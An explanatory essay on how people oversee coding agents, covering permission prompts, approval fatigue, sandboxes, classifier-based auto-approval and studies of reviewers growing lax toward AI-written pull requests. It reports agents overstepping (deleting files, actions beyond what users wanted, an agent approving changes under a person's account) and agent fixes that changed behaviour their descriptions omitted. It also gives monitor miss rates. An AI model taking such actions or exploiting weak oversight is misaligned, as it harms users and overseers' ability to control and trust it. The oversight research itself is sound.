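A coding agent may need its user's approval many times before the work is finished and a pull request reaches a reviewer. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might read some files, edit one, and then try to run a command. If the user's settings don't already allow the command, the agent pauses and displays it. The user can allow it once, allow all similar commands from then on, or refuse. After a refusal, the agent often looks for another way to do the job.

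Each approval decision is small and comes with little context. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The user has usually turned to other work while the agent runs. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said the prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

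Approved commands also take effect immediately. If one deletes a database or uploads a private file to a public website, the damage will not appear in the pull request, which only shows changes to the code. The approval prompt may be the only chance to stop the command.

### What a high approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

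As with pull requests, an approval rate this high could come from careful users who see mostly harmless commands or from users who click without reading. Anthropic suspects that users approve by reflex, partly because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. But users could reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care, because they may reject a plan when they prefer a different design, whereas most commands are routine steps in work they have already requested.

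Salerno and colleagues asked programmers about permission prompts. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

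The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. None of their own work was at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The fall from 17% to 5% could have several causes, because a tester who had seen 50 prompts had also spent longer on the task and seen 50 harmless commands in a row. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, a hit rate of 13.6% is hard to reconcile with the idea that users approve nearly everything because they have checked it.

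### From approving to interrupting

Users could supervise an agent without approving each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

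This is plausible, and 69.2% of the programmers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. But 40.2% also said they let agents run with little active monitoring. In Anthropic's sample, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the reasons given were mostly about getting the job done well.

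Interruption also works only if the user notices the problem in time. Someone watching an agent rewrite the wrong function can stop it after a minute and undo the edits, but a command that deletes files may finish before the user has read it.

### Alerts in hospitals and browsers

Doctors face a similar stream of interruptions from prescribing software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. As with permission prompts, many of those decisions may have been right, because the software also warns about risks that the doctor already knows about or that do not matter for the patient. But ignoring alerts can also let errors through, since correct alerts more than halved the errors in the prescribing experiment with medical students.

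In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test what drives overrides. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell as the share of repeat reminders for the same patient rose. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that many reminders in one visit, and repeats of earlier ones, do more harm than long exposure. However, patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and their doctors may have had more urgent things to do.

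Research on computer security warnings gives more direct evidence of habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them warnings repeatedly (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that, but it fell less when the warning's appearance changed each time. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). People heeded the permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance changed.

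People don't learn to ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that Chrome and Firefox users clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious websites. For warnings about faulty encryption, Chrome users clicked through about 70% and Firefox users a third, so a warning's design probably matters a great deal.

A coding agent could vary the appearance of its prompts in the same way, which might get users to look at them again, but this would not show them what is inside `setup.py`.

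### Sandboxes and automated approval

Annoying prompts can leave users with less protection than they started with. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex, the company's coding agent, had allowed every command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking.

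In a sandbox, the operating system lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers, so the agent needs permission only to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. The figures come from different products and may not count the same thing.

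A sandbox protects the user even if nobody is paying attention. To work well, it must limit both network and file access, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access could change the system to escape the sandbox. A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside the permitted folder, although programmers can usually restore those from version history.

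Automated approval goes further by having a second AI model, called a classifier, decide in the user's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project freely, while the classifier checks other actions, such as most shell commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

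Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The mode's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic warns that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and that it should not replace careful review of high-stakes systems.

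Having a person check the commands that the classifier allows might add little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

Classifiers also perform poorly when the user's request is vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three agents tasks such as cleaning up old files without saying whose files they could delete. The agents' automated checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Nothing in the request or the agent's findings ruled out 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions. When the researchers added the missing limits to the request, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of those 132. When the agents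 redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

These results suggest that users have an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant. Writing one sentence at the start of a task, such as "delete only my own files in the test folder", may use that knowledge better than approving or rejecting 50 individual commands.

### Prompts per hazard

Trębacz and colleagues report how much such filtering reduced approval prompts in OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have required the user's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

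Suppose an organisation's agents take ten times as many actions, so that 7,200 require approval, and 20 of those are real hazards. Without the filter, users see 360 prompts for every hazard. The filter denies 70 actions. If it catches 90% of hazards, roughly the rate OpenAI measured on artificial test cases, then 18 of the 70 denied actions are hazards, or one in every 3.9, and the other two hazards run without anyone seeing a prompt.

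How many hazards run in total depends on the user's hit rate, *h*:

no filter: 20 × (1 − *h*)

filter, with the user deciding on every denial: 2 + 18 × (1 − *h*)

In practice, only 30 of the 70 denials reach the user. If hazards are spread evenly among the denials, those 30 include about 7.7 hazards.

| User's hit rate | Hazards that run, no filter | User decides on all 70 denials | User decides on 30 denials |
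|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

If users are no more attentive than before, sending them every denial lets slightly more hazards through than having no filter. Most of the protection comes from denials that take effect without the user being asked. For a user who catches 90% of hazards, even the filter as deployed is slightly worse than no filter.

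The figure of 20 hazards is invented, and the number of prompts per hazard depends on it. With two hazards, users would face 3,600 prompts per hazard without the filter and about 39 with it. The example also assumes that the agent's alternatives are safe. If the filter missed 17% of hazards, as Anthropic's did on real cases, 3.4 of the 20 would run without users seeing them.

Research on baggage screening suggests that users should become more attentive when one prompt in four is a real hazard. The only direct evidence, from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), is less encouraging. In that study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others saw only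 ten prompts, because a model had approved eight harmless actions for them, yet they blocked 53.9%. But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, and many people would welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

### Improving the prompts that remain

A tool could ask for approval only when an action cannot be undone. Anthropic estimates, based on Claude's own classification, that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of programmers said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Irreversible actions are difficult to recognise, however, because whether a deletion can be undone depends on whether a backup exists.

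Standing rules set by the user blocked less overreach than individual approvals did. Yan had a third group decide in advance whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things and read private data. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who were asked about every action. The third group had chosen "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, though the experiment did not test this. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

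Explaining what an action would do has a larger measured benefit. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often because of an earlier step. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with forbidden data.

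| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance. Better prompts also took about twice as long, which is practical for three prompts a day but not for 300. Real users would also rarely find that half of an agent's requests are unsafe.

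Software can also force people to engage with a prompt, for instance by making them type part of it before the "approve" button works. Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) tested several such obstacles in *Your Attention Please*. They first had people click through the same dialog box many times, then put critical information in a field that had not mattered before. People whose dialog had an obstacle drawing attention to that field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog. Such obstacles also slow down every harmless request, so they suit the few prompts that remain after a sandbox or classifier has removed the rest.

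## 400 GitHub reviewers of AI-written changes

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review after months of reading agents' work, which an hour-long experiment cannot show. The study used AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The records covered about seven months, ending in July 2025. Of the 2,494 people who had reviewed these changes, 400 had done so at least ten times. Those 400 wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each.

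A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, formally request changes or just comment. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in date order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
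| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing halves instead of tenths gives a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The paper describes the fall in change requests from 11.2% to 5.6% as a difference between halves, but its table implies a fall from about 8.9% to 6.7%. The median time from an agent submitting a change to a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 in the second.

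From the first half to the second, the share of changes approved rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for 20%. The fall in change requests may not occur everywhere, since they rose in some company data.

Yu and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' changes. The changes did not get smaller over the period. Approvals correlated more closely with the number of agent changes a reviewer had already reviewed than with the date. Reviewers also did not become more lenient towards all changes. Between January and June 2025, their approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% of reviews to 29.1%, while their rate for agents' changes in the same projects rose from 30.7% to about 39%.

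### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good. A growing backlog may have slowed them down and eventually made them more inclined to approve. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews, which Yu and colleagues call reflexive habituation. This last explanation also covers complacency, since it depends on the agents' good record as well as on repetition.

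The researchers think habituation explains the rise in approvals better than well-founded trust does, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect each one as closely as before. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed commented about as much as they had at the start.

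This argument is weaker than it looks because reviewers with good reason to expect fewer faults also have good reason to spend less time looking for them. Yu and colleagues concede that some of the decline in effort may be rational. They also infer that changes waited longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but GitHub does not record reading time.

Workload remains a plausible explanation. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Only 7% of developers said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others. These answers are self-reported and date from over a year after the GitHub data ended, but they suggest that many developers have deliberately changed how they review.

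### Why the approval rate cannot decide

Suppose that half of an agent's changes are faulty, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones and never rejects a sound one. With *f* for the share of faulty changes and *h* for the hit rate,

share approved = (1 − *f*) + *f* × (1 − *h*)

which gives 60%. The approval rate can then rise to 68% either because the code improves or because the reviewer gets worse.

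| | Share faulty | Hit rate | Approved | Escaped faults, share of all changes | Approved changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0.80 | 60% | 10% | 17% |
| Better code | 40% | 0.80 | 68% | 8% | 12% |
| Laxer review | 50% | 0.64 | 68% | 18% | 26% |

Fewer faults escape than before if the code has improved, but the number nearly doubles if review has become laxer. The example leaves out a third possibility, that reviewers may get used to an agent's style and stop objecting to code that is odd but correct. This would raise approvals without letting any more faults through.

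We cannot tell the two cases apart by counting comments. In both, the reviewer sends back 32% of changes instead of 40%. If reviewers comment only on the changes they send back, comments fall by 20% in either case, close to the 22% drop that Yu and colleagues observed.

By the paper's own figures, the fall in line comments mostly reflects the rise in approvals, so it is not independent evidence of lower effort. If approvals never carried line comments and other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout the period, the rise in approvals alone would lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, close to the observed 0.79. If approvals carried 0.3 comments each, their rise would still explain about two-thirds of the fall.

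*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes how one maintainer reviewed two changes by the agent Devin. Early in the project's use of Devin, the maintainer asked for several revisions after it edited a file it should have left alone. Much later, the same maintainer approved another of Devin's changes with little discussion, after it had passed 13 of 15 automated checks. It is unclear whether Devin had improved, the later task was easier, or the maintainer had stopped checking its work.

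### What counts as a review

The approval rate in this study is the share of reviews that approve a change, and one change can receive several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice on each change before approving it, and later needs to comment only once, the approval rate rises from 33% to 50%, even though the reviewer eventually approves every change in both periods. The reviewer could need fewer comments because the agent has become better at following them or because the reviewer has become better at writing them.

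Repeated reviews were common. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which used the same dataset, found an average of 3.6 human reviews per Copilot change. People reviewing changes by Copilot, GitHub's own agent, account for much of the overall result. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points between halves (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin (3.8 points), OpenAI's Codex (1.8) and Cursor (−1.4) were all compatible with no change.

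*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorted human comments on agents' changes in AIDev and classed 28% as instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, rather than criticism of the code. In projects with both agents' and human-written changes, the share was 26% for agents' changes and under 2% for human-written ones. A reviewer who gives fewer instructions may be inspecting the code just as closely.

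The comparison with human-written changes has similar problems. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, counted changes instead of reviews in five busy projects from January to June 2025. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the human-written ones. Their study covers fewer projects and does not show a trend, but it casts doubt on the idea that reviewers had come to favour agents. Yu and colleagues also had only 207 reviews of human-written changes for July, when the gap looked widest, and they do not explain why approval of human-written changes fell. If developers were giving their easier tasks to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve, and the two approval rates would have moved apart even if reviewers' standards had not changed.

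The study's largest gap is that it did not measure code quality. All the agents received updates during 2025, so their code may well have improved. To test whether the code or the reviewers had changed, Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed more than one agent. Approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But this evidence comes from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and several agents could have improved at once.

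### How reviewers treat different agents

Later studies allow a rough check on whether trust follows quality. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated how likely each agent's changes were to be merged in popular Python projects up to November 2025. Kraishan searched the 90 days after each merge for signs that someone had undone the change.

| Agent | Chance of being merged | Reverted within 90 days | Who usually opens the change |
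|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84.3% | 10.5% | The developer |
| Codex | 73.5% | 6.1% | The developer |
| Cursor | 63.9% | 11.4% | The developer |
| Copilot | 59.6% | 12.5% | A bot account |
| Devin | 43.0% | 14.5% | A bot account |

The revert rate for human-written changes was 11.5%. Ranking the agents by how often their changes were merged gives the same order as ranking them by fewest reverts, except that Claude Code and Codex swap places. This is consistent with people trusting the better agents more. But the two studies cover different projects, developers give different agents different tasks, and reverts are a crude measure of quality. Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later edits to the change's main file, so some may concern other work. Faults that nobody noticed are not counted.

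Another explanation is that some developers probably check Codex's work before they open the pull request, where no one else can see it. Developers usually open Codex, Cursor and Claude Code changes from their own accounts. They also merged 81% to 95% of the accepted ones themselves in Qi and colleagues' sample of fixes meant to speed up software (last column). Other people merge Copilot's and Devin's changes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 56 of 364 merged changes had visible human feedback or edits, and 54 of those came from Copilot or Devin. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 1.31 human comments per Copilot change and 0.05 per Codex change.

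Others evidently do not. In one case Qi and colleagues describe, a project's owner opened a 19-line Codex change that was supposed to store the results of an audio calculation for reuse. The code never saved the value it needed, so the program kept repeating the calculation. The owner merged the change after four minutes without a comment.

Qi and colleagues also found that acceptance rises with an agent's record in a project. Maintainers accepted 37% of speed-up fixes from agents new to the project and 70% from agents with at least 20 earlier merges there. This may not be learned trust, because an agent can only reach 20 merges in a project whose maintainers are willing to merge agents' work. A merge was poor evidence that a fix worked. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less, and nine showed no significant gain or made the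 code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways the description did not mention. The researchers picked fixes they could test, so these shares may not apply to agents' changes in general, but the study of repeat reviewers lacks this kind of measurement.

### Signs of more review, not less

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. In a sample of 2,860 public projects, the share of merged agent changes with no visible human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written changes. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to two to three hours.

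This does not contradict Yu and colleagues, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes more lenient. It is evidence against a general decline in attention, though. How much of the review is independent depends on the definition. In 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person in the discussion was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if this developer counts as a reviewer of the agent's work, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own.

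Anyone repeating these studies on newer data will also have to check that the reviewers are people. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 12 weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. After the company began requiring approval from someone other than the author, GitHub recorded 86 approvals from Manji's account on colleagues' changes, all submitted by an agent. Some relayed Manji's decisions and others were the agent's own, but nobody had recorded which were which.

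### Rotation, streak audits and trend displays

Yu and colleagues suggest three remedies, none of which they tested. Teams could rotate reviewers so that no one handles too many of the agents' changes. They could have a second person inspect changes after a reviewer has approved many in a row. Or they could show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, next to data on faults found later.

Rotation would probably only delay the problem. The median reviewer in the study had written 17 reviews. If a team receives ten agent changes a day, a single reviewer reaches that number in two days, and five people taking turns each reach it in nine. Rotation could help more if time away restores attention, but the study did not test this. Rotation also has a drawback, because someone who has reviewed an agent for months may know its typical mistakes.

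Auditing reviewers after a long streak of approvals works best where faults are common. A careful reviewer who rightly approves 60% of changes has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of approving the next 20 in a row, so a streak that long is a strong warning. If 96% of changes deserve approval, the chance is 44%, and audits would mostly flag careful reviewers. A reviewer who rubber-stamps changes could also avoid an audit by sending back one in every 19 for something minor, such as a variable name. Re-reading a random sample of approvals would avoid both problems.

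If reviewers saw only their approval rate, they couldn't tell whether they had become lax or the code had improved. A rising rate might just make them more suspicious, like the volunteers who received false feedback about missed cancers. Data on later faults would help them tell the difference. It would also let them see the automation fail, which helped most in the life-support experiments. But each reviewer would have very little of this data. Someone who approved seven of 17 changes would expect fewer than one revert at Copilot's rate.

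### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether reviewers get worse by giving them dummy changes in their first weeks with an agent and again months later. Some changes would contain planted faults, equally hard to spot both times, and the rest would be sound. Hit rates and false alarm rates together would show whether reviewers had become worse at telling good code from bad or less willing to flag faults. If both rates stay the same while reviewers approve a larger share of real changes, the code has probably improved. Labelling some of the dummy changes as human-written would show whether any decline is specific to agents' code.

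Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.64, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect, would take about 120 planted faults at each stage. Forty reviewers would be enough if each saw three faults per stage. To test whether a remedy such as rotation keeps the later hit rate at 0.72 instead of 0.64, researchers would have to assign reviewers to it at random and plant about 530 faults in each group. Both figures assume independent results, but one person's hits and misses tend to be similar, so the real numbers would be higher.

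A cheaper study could use changes the 400 reviewers have already judged to find out whether they need a remedy, though it would not test one. Researchers would draw a random sample from each person's early and late reviews and have experts run the code and look for faults without seeing the dates or verdicts. Comparing the share of faulty changes in the two periods would show whether the agents had improved, and comparing the share among approved changes would show whether more faults were getting through.

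## Companies where AI increased the code awaiting review

Overload may explain why repeat reviewers on GitHub approved more of the agents' changes, but public data do not show how many hours a reviewer has or what other work is waiting. Some companies have let researchers study their internal records, which cover nearly everything their programmers submitted and reviewed.

### Ten longer changes instead of five short ones

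AI can increase both the number of changes and their length, and the two effects multiply. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that the median change at more than 400 companies grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. That is a rise of 64%, less than the near doubling claimed in the title.

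Suppose a reviewer used to receive five changes of the old size a day and now receives ten of the new size. The table uses SmartBear's limit of 400 lines an hour for both workloads, although the evidence for that limit is weak.

| Changes a day | Lines in each | Lines a day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 220 | 33 minutes |
| 5 | 72 | 360 | 54 minutes |
| 10 | 44 | 440 | 66 minutes |
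| 10 | 72 | 720 | 1.8 hours |

If the reviewer still has only 33 minutes a day, the queue may grow. The reviewer reads three of the ten changes properly and leaves seven. After 20 working days, about 140 changes are waiting, enough to fill the next 45 days. This keeps unread code from reaching users, but it delays sound changes as much as faulty ones.

The reviewer could instead read all ten changes less carefully, at about 1,300 lines an hour. Or the team could have people read three of the ten and merge the other seven with only an automated review or no review at all.

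If a reviewer catches 60% of faults at the normal pace, reading three changes in ten at random catches 18% of all faults. Skimming all ten lets fewer faults through only if the reviewer still catches more than 18% while skimming, and the Cisco data don't show whether that would happen. Skimming would have to catch even more to be the better choice if the seven unread changes were reviewed automatically, or if there were a good way to choose which three to read.

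### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within twelve months. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

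The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used AI. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already submitting far more changes than their colleagues before they had the tools. The researchers then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If the target led everyone to split their work into 10% more pull requests, for example, that increase would cancel out.

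The comparison could still mislead if developers also changed other habits in the month they started using AI. But their output had not been rising before then, and the median code change grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller changes would have reduced it.

Developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and by about half once they had used it a lot. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it AI caused.

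Reviewers had more changes to review, whatever the cause. The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The number of changes submitted per reviewer therefore roughly doubled.

The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the company announced its target. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. There were 310 changes in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025, and the table applies these shares to those counts.

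| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved the change without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

So people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, even though the share of changes they commented on fell by almost half. Since there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, each commented on about as many changes as before, on average. In He et al.'s own count, the median reviewer likewise commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. Of the 210 extra changes in the table, 184 received a silent approval or no human review.

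The reading load makes it unlikely that people read everything carefully, although a silent approval can follow a careful reading, and an AI reviewer may already have raised whatever a person would have said. The earlier example used median sizes, which understate the load because a few large changes contain many of the lines. The average change at this company had about 247 lines in early 2025 and 288 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, five changes of the 2025 size take about three hours to read, and ten of the 2026 size take more than seven. Few people can spend seven hours a day reviewing, though reviewers can probably skim some of those lines, such as files that a program generated.

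The time from the first saved edit to the end of review peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of changes took more than 66 hours. That figure then fell, mostly because fewer changes went through detailed human review, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. Among changes that did get a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and still around 73 hours in 2026. The drop in the overall figure could therefore be mistaken for faster reviewing.

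### What a steady share of reverts can show

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes by the end of the study. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. That is reasonable for faults that break something obvious within days, since a sharp rise in them should have led to more reverts.

A level share of reverts is much weaker evidence that review still worked. Suppose the share of faulty changes falls from 10% to 5% because the AI tools improve, while the share of those faults that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20% because they stop looking closely. Faults would get through in 4% of changes both before and after, so the share of reverts would stay level even though reviewers now miss four faults in five. The company would find out only when the code got worse again.

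Counting reverts also misses faults that programmers fix with a new change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for changes of all kinds. More new faults could explain the difference, but so could developers using AI to clear a backlog of old ones. AI tools also give changes more consistent titles than people do, which makes their bug fixes easier to count.

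To look for hasty repairs, the researchers tracked developers for a week after they merged a change that the company had labelled as AI-authored. The developers opened a bug fix in the same codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after their other changes. But they also opened changes with new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than occupied with fixing mistakes. The researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

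Some faults appear too late for any of these measures to catch. The login check that mixed up two time zones could stay in place for a year without anyone reverting it, and the data end in April 2026. The data also don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

### Slower review at 655 firms

This was a single, unusually keen company. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied hundreds of firms, using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. They compared firms before and after adopting AI coding tools, using differences in when they adopted them. Their August version covered 718 firms. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. From that version, Woodruff gives these estimates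 of what happened after firms adopted coding agents.

| | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44.0% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

In the August version, Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revisions. Two days before writing about the November version, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by rubber-stamping it. After seeing the new figures, he decided he had been wrong.

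Reviewers at these companies wrote more comments and asked for more revisions. This is the best evidence against a general shift to rubber-stamping, because reviewers who approve whatever arrives have no reason to do either. On GitHub, however, Yu and colleagues found that people wrote fewer comments and requested fewer changes as they reviewed more of the agents' work.

However, reviewers may object more often because more of the code is faulty, and Chen and Stratton's model allows for AI to change the quality of the code under review. Suppose the share of faulty changes doubles from 20% to 40%, while the share of those faults that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 45%. Reviewers then look stricter because they send back 18% of all changes instead of 12%, but the faulty changes they approve rise from 8% of all changes to 22%.

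The bug reports make anything that bad unlikely. With 35.7% more changes, escaped faults stay level only if the number per change falls by about 26%. If AI code was no better than human code, reviewers must have caught a larger share of its faults. AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, may have caught some of them. But a bug report exists only if somebody notices the fault and files one, and Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on production incidents.

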